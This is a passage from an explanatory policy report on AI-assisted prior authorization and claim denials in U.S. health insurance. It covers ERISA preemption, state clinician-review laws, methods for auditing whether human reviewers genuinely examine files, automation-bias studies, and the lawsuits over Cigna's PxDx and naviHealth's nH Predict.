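CMS hired technology companies to run the reviews. A doctor or hospital can request approval before treatment, or skip that step and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. The contractor's software may help process a request, but when CMS announced the model in 2025, it stated that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make any decision that a service does not meet Medicare's coverage rules. As written, this is a strong requirement because it makes a qualified person responsible for each refusal.

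CMS pays the contractors a share of the money Medicare saves through their reviews, adjusted for the quality of their work, so the clinician who decides on a refusal works for a company that earns more when its clinicians refuse more. The quality adjustment may restrain this incentive, but that depends on how CMS measures wrong refusals, and a wrong refusal may never be counted if the patient gives up without resubmitting the request.

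In September 2025, before the pilot started, members of a House health subcommittee heard warnings that vendors might profit from denials and that human reviewers could be primed to accept them, according to Particle News' *House health panel presses AI guardrails in care*. Representative Greg Landsman called for CMS to shut the program down.

The complaints since January have mostly been about delay. Tahir describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who for several years had driven two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal epidural. In February his clinic unexpectedly told him that he needed approval first. He made a second trip about a month later for the injection, bringing his driving to ten hours. The clinic then wanted him back a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he did not go.

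Curry got his injection, so his story is evidence about the burden of the process, not about wrongful refusals. Judging the clinician review would require knowing how often clinicians disagree with the software, how long they spend on each file, and how many refusals the contractors later reverse. In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Henry Bair argues that private insurers and state Medicaid programs may copy WISeR, so CMS should be explicit about what the algorithms do, let patients and clinicians contest decisions, and include outcomes that matter to patients in its evaluation. Savings alone would be nearly useless for judging the review, because a contractor saves money on correct and incorrect refusals alike.

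### How federal law displaces state review rules

A state can require a doctor to decide every refusal and still leave most workers in the state unprotected. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, explains why. Three parts of ERISA operate in sequence, as Oliva sets out:

1. **The "relate to" clause.** ERISA overrides state laws that relate to an employee benefit plan. Courts consider, among other things, whether the state law binds plan administrators to particular choices or prevents them from using the same practices nationwide.
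2. **The savings clause.** State laws that regulate insurance survive. A law qualifies if it is specifically directed at the insurance industry and substantially affects how insurer and insured pool risk.
3. **The deemer clause.** A state may not treat a self-funded plan as an insurer, so the savings clause cannot rescue a state law as applied to one.

Suppose a state requires a clinician to make every adverse determination. The law relates to benefit plans because it tells administrators how to process claims. It has a good claim to survive federal preemption as a regulation of insurance when an employer buys insurance, but it probably fails when an employer funds its own plan, even if the same insurer runs both plans.

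States also have little power over Medicare Advantage, but CMS has its own review rule for those plans. The Department of Labor has no matching rule for initial denials in self-funded plans, so the gap is much wider for employees in those plans.

The Trump administration wants to go further and displace state laws on AI. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that restricts state AI regulation and sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so an insurer that stopped complying because of this one would be taking a serious risk. But the order can lead to lawsuits, and a court could then block a particular law.

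In 2026 the administration followed the order with *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which recommends that Congress adopt national standards that would preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. States would still be free to enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. KFF notes that the framework contains no recommendations specific to health care or claims review, and considers it an open question whether the federal government can preempt state consumer protections in this area.

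State review laws could fall on either side of that line. A law that forbids insurers to let an algorithm deny care is plainly about AI, while one that requires a licensed doctor to make every denial, without mentioning technology, looks more like ordinary insurance regulation, even though it forbids the same conduct. If Congress adopted the framework's distinction, a state would do better with the second wording.

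Congress has yet to enact the framework. In 2025 Republicans tried and failed to include a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget law. Any preemption bill still pending when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. The White House has also turned to other subjects, and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2 as a shift towards national security and cybersecurity. For now, an analyst should treat a state's review law as binding on the insurers it covers unless a court has blocked it, and should check for new litigation before relying on it.

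### The payer rows of the pneumonia case

Once the plan types are settled, the analyst can fill in the remaining rows. The software is probably not a device in any of them, so the legal definition that matters is the plan's.

| Output | Patient | Legal definition | Words that trigger human review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility approved | Woman | Medicare Advantage plan | An expected refusal, whole or partial, on medical necessity | None required, because the plan approved the request |
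| Nursing facility approved | Man | Employee benefit plan under ERISA | An appeal against a refusal | None required, because there is nothing to appeal |
| Coverage ends after 14 days | Woman | Medicare Advantage plan | As above, with the 2024 guidance on predicted stays | The plan must reassess her, and a professional must review any refusal of further days as not medically necessary |
| Coverage ends after 14 days | Man | Employee benefit plan under ERISA | An appeal against a refusal that rests on medical judgment | None required at first; on appeal the plan must consult a professional |
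| Hospital's payment reduced | Woman | Medicare Advantage plan | As for the approval | Probably none, if the dispute is about coding |
| Hospital's payment reduced | Man | Employee benefit plan under ERISA | As for the approval | Probably none, unless the change raises his share of the bill and he appeals |

The last two rows are the least certain. The plan accepts that the woman needed hospital care and disputes only whether her record supports a diagnosis of sepsis. That is a medical question in the ordinary sense, but the plan can describe it as a correction to a billing code, and the hospital's remedy then depends mainly on its contract with the insurer. An auditor should read the explanation the plan sent to the hospital, because the Medicare Advantage rule may apply if the plan called some of the treatment unnecessary there.

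The two patients' cases differ most on day 14, if both are still too weak to go home. The woman's plan must reassess her condition rather than rely on the prediction made when she arrived. If it wants to deny more days as medically unnecessary, a professional with suitable expertise must review the denial before the plan issues it.

The man's plan approved 14 days, so it may not have refused anything when they run out. The facility has to request more days. Software can deny that request without any clinician seeing it, and the plan has to consult one only if he appeals. If the appeal fails, he can usually ask for external review, but by then he has either left the facility or run up a bill.

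State law is unlikely to help an employee whose employer funds its own health plan. If he lived in Illinois and his employer had bought insurance instead, a clinical peer would have to make any denial based on medical necessity, even though the employer, the insurer and quite possibly the software would be the same.

The analyst's remaining sources for the man are two private documents, the plan document and the contract between his employer and the insurer that administers the plan. ERISA does not stop an employer from requiring a doctor to review every refusal before it goes out. If the contract requires this, the analyst should enter it on the map as a contractual duty and name whoever at the employer checks that the insurer complies.

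## Reading a review rule for the decisions it omits

If the man in the pneumonia case had worked for an employer that bought insurance, a state review law could have applied to his plan. It still might not have covered the decisions that affected him, because these laws cover only some of a plan's decisions.

By summer 2026, thirteen states had laws on AI in coverage or payment decisions. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a guide from a company that runs conferences for health plans, lists seven states that acted in 2026 (Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington) and six that acted earlier (Arizona, California, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas). The total depends on which laws are counted. RISE includes Illinois for a 2026 law on downcoding but treats Indiana's 2026 law on the same subject separately. The law firm Holland & Knight's *state ai health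 tracker* also lists an Arkansas law that never mentions AI but in effect stops insurers from using AI alone to refuse prior authorization. The new laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

### The operative clause

Summaries of a rule often describe its operative clause, the sentence that forbids or requires something, too broadly. According to a March letter from the California Hospital Association (2024), the bill that became California's 2024 act would originally have required a physician to supervise AI that informed decisions to "approve, modify, or deny" requests. By July, the bill's clause on who must decide covered only denials, delays and modifications. But the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, still mentioned approvals.

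Summaries of Georgia's 2026 law differ on the review it requires. RISE describes a duty to have a licensed provider review and approve each adverse determination. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes a review in which a clinical peer "participates", which might mean only answering a question from the person who makes the decision. An analyst advising a Georgia insurer needs to read the bill itself.

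Five questions find most of the omissions:

1. Does the clause cover approvals as well as denials?
2. Does it cover refusals for reasons other than medical necessity?
3. Does it cover payment cuts after the patient has received care?
4. Does it forbid software to decide, or only to be the "sole" basis for a decision?
5. Does it bind the insurer's contractors?

| State and year | Trigger words or event | Reviewer required | What falls outside |
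|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care, "in whole or in part" on medical necessity | Licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Approvals, on the better reading; benefit exclusions; pure coding disputes |
| Illinois, 2024 | "Adverse determinations regarding the medical necessity" of care | Clinical peer, from the same profession and a similar specialty to those who usually manage the condition | Approvals by accredited software; claim checks limited to documentation or coding |
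| Texas, 2025 | Software may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" | The new section names none | Approvals; delays; administrative support; fraud detection |
| Washington, 2026 | Denial of a prior authorization request on medical necessity | Licensed physician or health professional | Approvals; payment cuts after care |

### Why approvals are usually outside

All four states let software approve care without human review. Illinois is the most explicit. Its *Public Act 103-0656* lets an accredited automated process certify that care is medically necessary or refer a case to a clinical peer for a possible denial.

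The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) is best read as allowing software to approve care, although its wording leaves some doubt. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care, then adds that only a licensed professional may make "a determination of medical necessity". An approval is also such a determination, so a literal reader could conclude that the act bans automatic approvals. However, the sentence refers back to a subdivision that restricts only denials and modifications, and another subdivision allows "health plan personnel" to approve care without requiring them to be licensed.

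Legislators have good reasons to leave automatic approvals outside human review. An automatic approval saves time and gives the patient what a doctor has already recommended. The California bill's author warned that inaccurate denials could lead to serious harm and even death. Insurers told the committee that automated tools had been making their work more efficient for years.

But automatic approvals have drawbacks. Insurers use prior authorization partly to avoid paying for unnecessary care, which helps keep premiums down, and a poorly designed program could approve a great deal of such care. Unnecessary operations also expose patients to risk. Perhaps the most serious objection concerns the requests that the software does not approve. These may wait longer for a human reviewer than before if the plan has cut its reviewing staff because software handles the easy cases. The reviewer also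 knows that the software did not approve them, which may make a refusal more likely.

California partly addresses the delay by setting deadlines. A plan normally has five business days to decide after receiving the information it needs, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. With deadlines like these, leaving approvals to software seems reasonable if someone also checks how often reviewers refuse the remaining cases and why.

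### Reasons other than medical necessity

A health plan that refuses to cover a nursing facility stay might say that the patient does not need one, that the policy excludes that kind of care, or that the hospital forgot to attach the physiotherapist's notes. The same program could produce all three explanations, but most state review laws clearly cover only the one about medical need. Because the plan writes the explanation, it has some influence over whether the review requirement applies.

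Because California's rule includes the phrase "in whole or in part," a refusal that cites both an exclusion and a lack of medical need still requires a professional. If documents are missing, the plan must tell the doctor and the patient in writing what it needs and when it expects to decide, but a clinician does not have to send that notice.

The Texas Legislature used a wider definition of an adverse determination, which also covers findings that care is inappropriate, experimental or investigational. Illinois's definition is wider still. It includes refusals over the setting, level or effectiveness of care, and some decisions to substitute another treatment without the agreement of the patient or doctor. But the Illinois clinical peer requirement applies to adverse determinations "regarding the medical necessity" of care, and an insurer could argue that a dispute about the setting does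 not always meet that description.

In California, when a plan denies, delays or modifies a request, its written notice to the doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the responsible health professional. An analyst can use this rule as a quick test. If the notice includes no name, either the plan has broken the rule or it considers the refusal outside it, and the analyst should ask why.

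### Payment cuts after care

California's act applies to review before, during and after care. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) confirms this for the insurers the department regulates. Texas does much the same by defining an adverse determination to include care "provided or proposed to be provided".

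The limits on AI that Washington and Iowa adopted in 2026 concern prior authorization. If an insurer in Washington let software decide after a patient's treatment that part of it had been unnecessary, the 2026 clause on denials would not require a person to review that decision, though other insurance rules might.

Illinois's review rule covers some refusals to pay after care, but its definition of retrospective review excludes claim checks limited to "veracity of documentation or accuracy of coding". The state has since legislated on this gap through the Transparency in Downcoding Act. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) explains that software may flag a claim under the act, but a person must make or review every decision to downcode it. The act takes effect on January 1, 2028.

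RISE reports that since July 1, 2026, Indiana law has barred insurers from downcoding a claim solely on the basis of AI without a health care professional's review. The summaries of the Illinois act mention only a person, not a qualified reviewer.

### What a signature can satisfy

Several states prohibit AI from being the "sole" basis for refusing coverage. Nebraska's version bars reviewers from basing coverage decisions solely on an AI algorithm, according to an article on Mondaq. If a doctor signs a list of software-recommended refusals, the insurer can argue that the algorithm was not the sole basis. The phrase "solely automated" in data protection law creates a similar difficulty.

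The word "solely" weakens a review rule less when the rule also imposes another duty. Iowa also requires a qualified reviewer or clinical peer to make each denial. Washington requires the reviewer to consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Utah will require reviewers to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Utah's requirement is an improvement because it addresses how the reviewer thinks, but a reviewer who glances at the chart and then adopts the software's advice could still claim not to have relied on it "solely".

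Texas legislators considered three versions of this limit:

- The first draft of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) barred an algorithm from being the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.
- A substitute draft barred using software to suggest, recommend or assist in making an adverse determination, as well as to make one.
- The enacted text bars using software to "make, wholly or partly," an adverse determination.

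The enacted version is stricter than the first draft on the role of software, but it no longer mentions delay. Its treatment of recommendations is unclear. Suppose software advises a refusal and a doctor agrees after reading the file. Legislators removed "suggest" and "recommend" from the ban, so the insurer can argue that advice is still lawful. The patient can reply that advice the doctor adopts contributed to the determination, and that otherwise "partly" would mean very little. Both readings are plausible, and the state insurance commissioner, who may audit a reviewer's use of these systems at any time, will probably have to choose between them during an audit.

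California avoids the problem by banning software from making the decision "in whole or in part" on medical necessity and by listing what the professional must review and consider. A signature alone does not satisfy that clause, but someone would still have to prove that the professional did nothing else.

### Insurers and their contractors

An insurer may hire another company to review requests, and that company may use a third company's software. If a law binds only "the insurer", the reviewing company can argue that it is not an insurer, and the insurer can argue that it did not use the software.

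California's act covers a health plan and "any entity with which it contracts" for utilization review. Even if a plan only works through an entity that uses the software, the plan must ensure that the software meets the act's standards. State regulators may inspect the software, so the plan needs a contract that requires its vendor to cooperate. Texas instead puts the duty on the "utilization review agent", while Washington names health care benefit managers as well as insurers.

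Illinois goes further than most states. It exempts self-insured ERISA plans from its rules on review programs, but applies those rules to "persons conducting a utilization review program on behalf of these health plans". Under this wording, the company that administers the man's actual, self-funded plan would need a clinical peer to make its medical necessity denials, even though his employer is exempt. ERISA may displace that duty, but the administrator can't assume that the legislature exempted it.

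A state can also set terms for its own workers' health coverage. In *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*, Golvala (2026) reported on September 16 that Connecticut had announced rules on insurers' use of AI in those plans. The state comptroller, Sean Scanlon, wants legislators to enact similar rules for all state-regulated plans. Connecticut already has one of the thirteen state laws, so his request suggests he considers it inadequate. For now, a state employee and a neighbour with private insurance may have different protection against the same software. The five questions apply to the text of these rules too, because an announcement that a state regulates AI doesn't establish that a person must review every refusal.

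### The last two rows of the pneumonia case

Suppose again that the man's employer had bought insurance, so state law applied when his plan limited his nursing facility coverage to the predicted 14 days.

Whether the plan refused anything depends on what the hospital requested. If the hospital asked for 21 days, the plan modified the request under California's rule, and under Illinois's it reduced the duration of a benefit. In either state, a qualified professional would have to make that decision if it rested on medical necessity. In Texas, the plan would in effect have found the other seven days unnecessary, which is an adverse determination, so software could not make it. If the hospital asked only for a nursing facility, without specifying a number of days, the plan granted the whole request and none of these clauses clearly applies yet.

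The legal position changes if the facility asks on day 13 for another week. In California and Illinois, only a professional may refuse the request on grounds of medical necessity, and in Texas software may not make that refusal, even in part. In Washington, the answer depends on whether a request for more days counts as a prior authorization request. Under a rule with only a "sole basis" test, a doctor's signature beneath the predicted date might be enough to comply.

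California also bars a health plan from discontinuing care during a concurrent review until it has notified the treating provider and that provider has agreed to a suitable care plan. The man could use this rule if the plan refused the extra week. The plan might reply that it had discontinued nothing and that the approved period had run out.

The reduced payment is harder to fit into these laws. Washington's denial clause does not apply because the reduction is not a prior authorization decision. The California and Texas laws cover decisions made after care, but the insurer disputes the sepsis diagnosis on the bill, not the need for treatment. Illinois's 2024 act excludes reviews limited to coding accuracy, though the hospital could argue that deciding whether a patient had sepsis is a clinical judgment.

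Indiana's downcoding law appears to fit best because it concerns the reduction itself. The 2026 Illinois act may also fit once it takes effect, but the hospital would have to check how the act defines downcoding. The act requires reviewers to apply the American Medical Association's coding guidelines for procedures and services, and this dispute is about a diagnosis.

### What insurers promised

In June 2025 the Trump administration announced that dozens of insurers had signed a voluntary six-part pledge to improve prior authorization. The insurers committed to professional review of clinical denials, but not to human review of approvals, purely administrative refusals or payment cuts after care. The state laws have some of the same limits.

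*Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reported that within a year some insurers had declined to sign an update to the pledge, and that some now say they will not carry out all of it. The industry's trade group, AHIP, states that plans have eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, a reduction of 11 per cent. That implies more than 50 million remain, and AHIP's figure does not show who reviews the denials among them.

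Representative Greg Murphy, a Republican physician who took part in the original announcement, now says the pledge has "no teeth". Sabrina Corlette, who studies health insurance at Georgetown University, told Sausser and Rayasam that voluntary insurer pledges rarely help patients. The analyst should ask the administrator of the man's self-funded employer plan whether it signed the update and whether its promise covers that plan.

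## Checking whether the human review takes place

Before the woman's Medicare Advantage plan can refuse to pay for her nursing facility after day 14 on the grounds that she no longer needs it, a suitable professional must review the refusal. A doctor's name on the letter does not establish that the doctor read her file. An auditor has to determine whether the doctor did from records the plan keeps mostly for other reasons.

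Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They wrote their framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, partly in response to the EU AI Act's article on oversight. A reviewer can correct an error only if it is detectable, the reviewer can recognise it, and intervening has an effect. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

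An auditor can look at how long reviewers take, what they see, how often they change the software's output, whether they are free to disagree, and what happens on appeal. Any of these can mislead on its own.

### Time per case

The cheapest check needs only a staff list and a count of denials. Suppose an insurer has ten physicians who each work eight hours a day, and it issues 4,000 denials a day:

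- 10 physicians × 8 hours × 3,600 seconds = 288,000 seconds
- 288,000 seconds ÷ 4,000 denials = 72 seconds per denial

This is the most time the physicians could spend on an average denial if they took no breaks, approved nothing and never called a patient's doctor. If they spend half the day on other work, the figure falls to 36 seconds.

In 72 seconds, a physician may be able to notice that a request concerns the wrong patient, but probably can't read the records of someone recovering from pneumonia. The auditor should ask for the time spent on each decision, because an average gives little information about any one case. If the physicians spend 5 seconds on half of the denials, they can spend 139 seconds on each of the others and still average 72.

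The best-known figure of this kind concerns the insurer Cigna and its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software, which compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the system over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former executives. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

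The doctors signed off on claims in batches, so 1.2 seconds is the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it. The doctors may not have looked at each claim for even that long. Dozens of denials with the same timestamp are therefore stronger evidence than a low average that claims were not reviewed individually.

A fast denial may still be correct, because the time spent on a claim only indicates whether a review could have happened. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor who opened the file might well reach the same answer. Long times are even weaker evidence, because a file can stay open on the screen while the reviewer does something else.

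### What the reviewer sees and changes

The auditor should ask the plan to reproduce the reviewer's screen as it appeared at the time of the decision. If it showed a recommendation to deny and a software-written summary, the reviewer may never have seen the evidence for approval. Logs of which documents the reviewer opened help, though they can't establish that the reviewer read them.

Mello and colleagues would go further, recommending that insurers attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a professional assesses the rest without seeing an AI summary of the file or a recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save insurers less time. The proposal would make audits easier, though, because a reviewer who has seen no recommendation cannot have copied it.

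Where reviewers do see a recommendation, an auditor can request the share they change, but also has to have independent clinicians re-examine a sample of both the changed and the unchanged cases. A reviewer who changes none of 5,000 recommendations may be approving them automatically, or the software may be very good at simple cases. Even if 50 of 1,000 recommendations are mistaken and the reviewer changes exactly 50, the reviewer could have corrected every mistake, or could have missed them all and changed 50 correct ones.

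The dispute over nH Predict shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a change. The software compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will need a nursing facility. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired in 2020 and which has also served Humana. Patients in Medicare Advantage plans are suing both insurers.

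UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the process. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physician medical directors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when they review whether the stay should continue.

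Even if all of this is accurate, the software influences when someone reviews whether a patient should leave. A patient reviewed on day 12 may face a refusal a week earlier than one reviewed on day 19. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule.

Barrows, Hagood and colleagues (2024) allege in *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in their suit against Humana, that the company and naviHealth set targets to keep stays within 1 per cent of the length the software projected. For a 14-day prediction, 1 per cent is about three hours, so a target applied to each patient would in practice require the stay to end on the predicted day. The complaint takes this allegation from reporting by the news outlet STAT, and Humana denies the plaintiffs' account.

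An auditor could compare predicted and actual end dates across many patients. Close agreement would fit the plaintiffs' account but also UnitedHealth's, because a review scheduled for around the predicted date tends to produce a decision around then. The auditor could learn more from patients whose condition worsened after the prediction. If their end dates did not change, the clinical notes probably had little influence.

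In a process like UnitedHealth's, the auditor should also ask how often medical directors approve the cases that coordinators refer to them. If the directors almost never do, the referral is in effect the denial, unless the coordinators refer only cases that clearly don't qualify for coverage.

### Freedom to disagree

Reviewers may have formal authority to overrule software but good reasons not to do so. Barrows and colleagues allege that employees who departed from nH Predict's projections faced discipline or dismissal. They also allege that naviHealth gave its employees a budget for length of stay and paid bonuses to those who came in under it. The plaintiffs make this second claim "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not yet have direct evidence for it.

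In the UnitedHealth case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9 is a useful guide to the evidence an auditor might request. A magistrate judge required the company to hand over:

- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay;
- documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and whether its designers intended it to replace physicians' decisions;
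- records of the company's internal AI review board;
- documents on the savings it expected from acquiring naviHealth.

UnitedHealth must also name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The judge did not require the source code or underlying data because she did not consider them relevant to the contract claims. An auditor checking human review can take a similar approach, since pay records are likely to explain a reviewer's behaviour better than code does.

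A written target does not prove that a particular reviewer followed it, and a manager can apply pressure without writing anything down. Confidential interviews with current and former reviewers can provide some of the missing evidence.

Clinicians who treat patients have different incentives. For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about a mock AI tool that recommends drugs. The physicians would avoid the tool's advice if they were unsure of their legal liability. Some clinicians may therefore reject good recommendations, and simply counting changed outputs would make these rejections look like independent judgment. Nineteen interviews can't establish how common this is, and a reviewer at an insurer doesn't face the same legal exposure as a prescribing doctor.

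### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Critics of nH Predict often cite a 90 per cent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, where the plaintiffs based it on the share of challenged denials that patients eventually got reversed. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, is right to distinguish that share from an error rate.

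Suppose a plan issues 10,000 denials. Patients appeal 10 per cent of them, and 80 per cent of the appeals succeed:

| Group | Denials | What the appeals reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 800 | Wrong |
| Appealed and upheld | 200 | Right |
| Never appealed | 9,000 | Nothing |

The known errors are 800 of 10,000 denials, or 8 per cent. If every denial that nobody appealed was correct, the true error rate is also 8 per cent. If every one of them was wrong, it is 9,800 of 10,000, or 98 per cent. The 80 per cent reversal rate is compatible with any error rate in that range.

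The real figures for Medicare Advantage give a similar range. Potter reports that in 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests, that patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and that more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. If exactly 80 per cent had succeeded, between 9.6 and 97.6 per cent of all denials would be wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

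The complaint against Humana combines a reversal rate of over 90 per cent, again alleged upon information and belief, with an appeal rate of 0.2 per cent. On those numbers, only about 0.18 per cent of denials would be known errors, and the true error rate could be almost anything. The appeal rate also comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans, for which Potter's figure is about 60 times higher.

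Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but some of the sickest may be unable to, and their denials may be just as bad.

Even the lower limit of 8 per cent rests on the assumption that a reversed denial was wrong. A plan may reverse a denial because the doctor sent a missing document, and the first decision may have been reasonable without it. The Humana complaint also alleges that the company chooses not to contest some appeals that reach an administrative law judge and pays the claims instead. If so, some reversals reflect a decision about litigation rather than a judgment about the patient.

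None of this measures the software's accuracy either. Its error rate would be the share of all its recommendations that were wrong, including wrong approvals, which patients don't appeal. A wrong denial may also come from a human reviewer who overruled a correct recommendation. Barrows and colleagues argue that the high reversal rate shows both that nH Predict is inaccurate and that human review is lacking. The rate alone can't show either, because careless doctors working without software could produce the same one.

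An auditor can narrow the range by taking a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed and asking independent clinicians to decide them from scratch. Suppose the clinicians examine 400 of the 9,000 and find 60 wrong, or 15 per cent. The estimate for all denials is then the 8 per cent already known plus 15 per cent of the remaining 90 per cent, or 21.5 per cent. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is roughly 18 to 25 per cent. This takes a few weeks of clinicians' time and gives a far better estimate than the appeals do.

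Trends in denials also need careful interpretation. In the March order, the judge cited a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but UnitedHealth took on naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so the increase doesn't show which of them was responsible.

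### Experiments on automation bias

Experimenters can measure automation bias directly because they know which recommendations are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and were randomly divided into two groups. Each physician worked through six written cases with access to advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

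The physicians who received the faulty advice averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They were free to ignore the advice and had been taught to evaluate it. The study was small, but it suggests that training alone may not be enough to make review effective.

Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomly assigned 92 physicians to manage five written cases with either GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. However, they did not score clearly better or worse than GPT-4 alone, so the trial gives no clear evidence that the physicians improved on its answers.

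Both trials used models that are now old, and neither tested people who review insurance claims. These reviewers decide whether to pay for a patient's treatment, often under time pressure, and their employer saves money when they refuse. The results could be worse in that setting, but they could also be better, because judging one request against written criteria is a narrower task than managing a patient.

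A regulator could run a similar test inside an insurer. It would take closed files with known correct answers, attach wrong recommendations to 50 of them, and mix the files into a reviewer's ordinary work. No decision on these files would take effect. If the reviewer caught 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, the detection rate would be 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. It would be better to test several reviewers without telling them which week the test will take place.

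### Where the cases stand

By the latest filings, from July to September 2026, no court had decided whether PxDx or nH Predict replaced human review.

| Defendant | Main allegation | Response | Rulings so far | Next steps in the latest filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna (PxDx) | Doctors denied thousands of claims at once without meaningful review | Asked the court to dismiss the case | Some claims may proceed | Class certification brief proposed for October 29, 2026, and Cigna's opposition for January 11, 2027 |
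| UnitedHealth (nH Predict) | Software replaced physicians in denying care | Physicians make every medical necessity denial | Two contract-based claims may proceed; federal law preempts most others | Plaintiffs' expert disclosures due October 14, 2026; other dates to be agreed |
| Humana (nH Predict) | Software replaced physicians in denying care | Physicians make every denial | Contract, fraud, unjust enrichment and good faith claims may proceed | Humana's response on class certification due January 13, 2027 |
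| UMR (Department of Labor) | Bulk denials without individual evaluation | Settled | None on whether the allegations were true | None |

Class certification is a judge's decision to let a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. A class action can show how the insurer's whole process worked, while a single patient's case can establish only how the insurer treated that patient.

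In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's physicians used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed part of the case in March 2025, including the claims for denied benefits, but let the plaintiffs try to restate them. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Having to show that the software was used is a serious obstacle for patients who sue, because they usually cannot see which software processed their claim.

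The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 24 names two remaining plaintiffs and records that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties are coordinating witness questioning with a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. Trial is currently set for November 30, 2027.

The surviving claims against UnitedHealth concern its promise, in its coverage documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. A jury could therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without deciding whether its reviews met Medicare's standard. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class. Three days earlier, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave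 the plaintiffs more time for their expert evidence.

Humana told the court in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that it "did not use nH Predict to make adverse coverage determinations" and that physician medical directors decide each case individually. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge let the main claims proceed in August 2025. The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim. In its July *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the plaintiffs until October 15 to seek class certification. The last brief on that question is due in April 2027.

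**UMR.** This is the only one of the four cases brought by a regulator. In 2023 the Department of Labor sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that administers self-funded plans, alleging that it denied emergency room claims based on diagnosis codes alone and denied every claim for urine drug screening for about three years. The case settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. It is still the most relevant of the four to the man in the pneumonia case, whose employer funds its own plan. The department did not need a rule on AI because it relied on the ordinary duty to review claims fairly.

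### Auditing the decision on day 14

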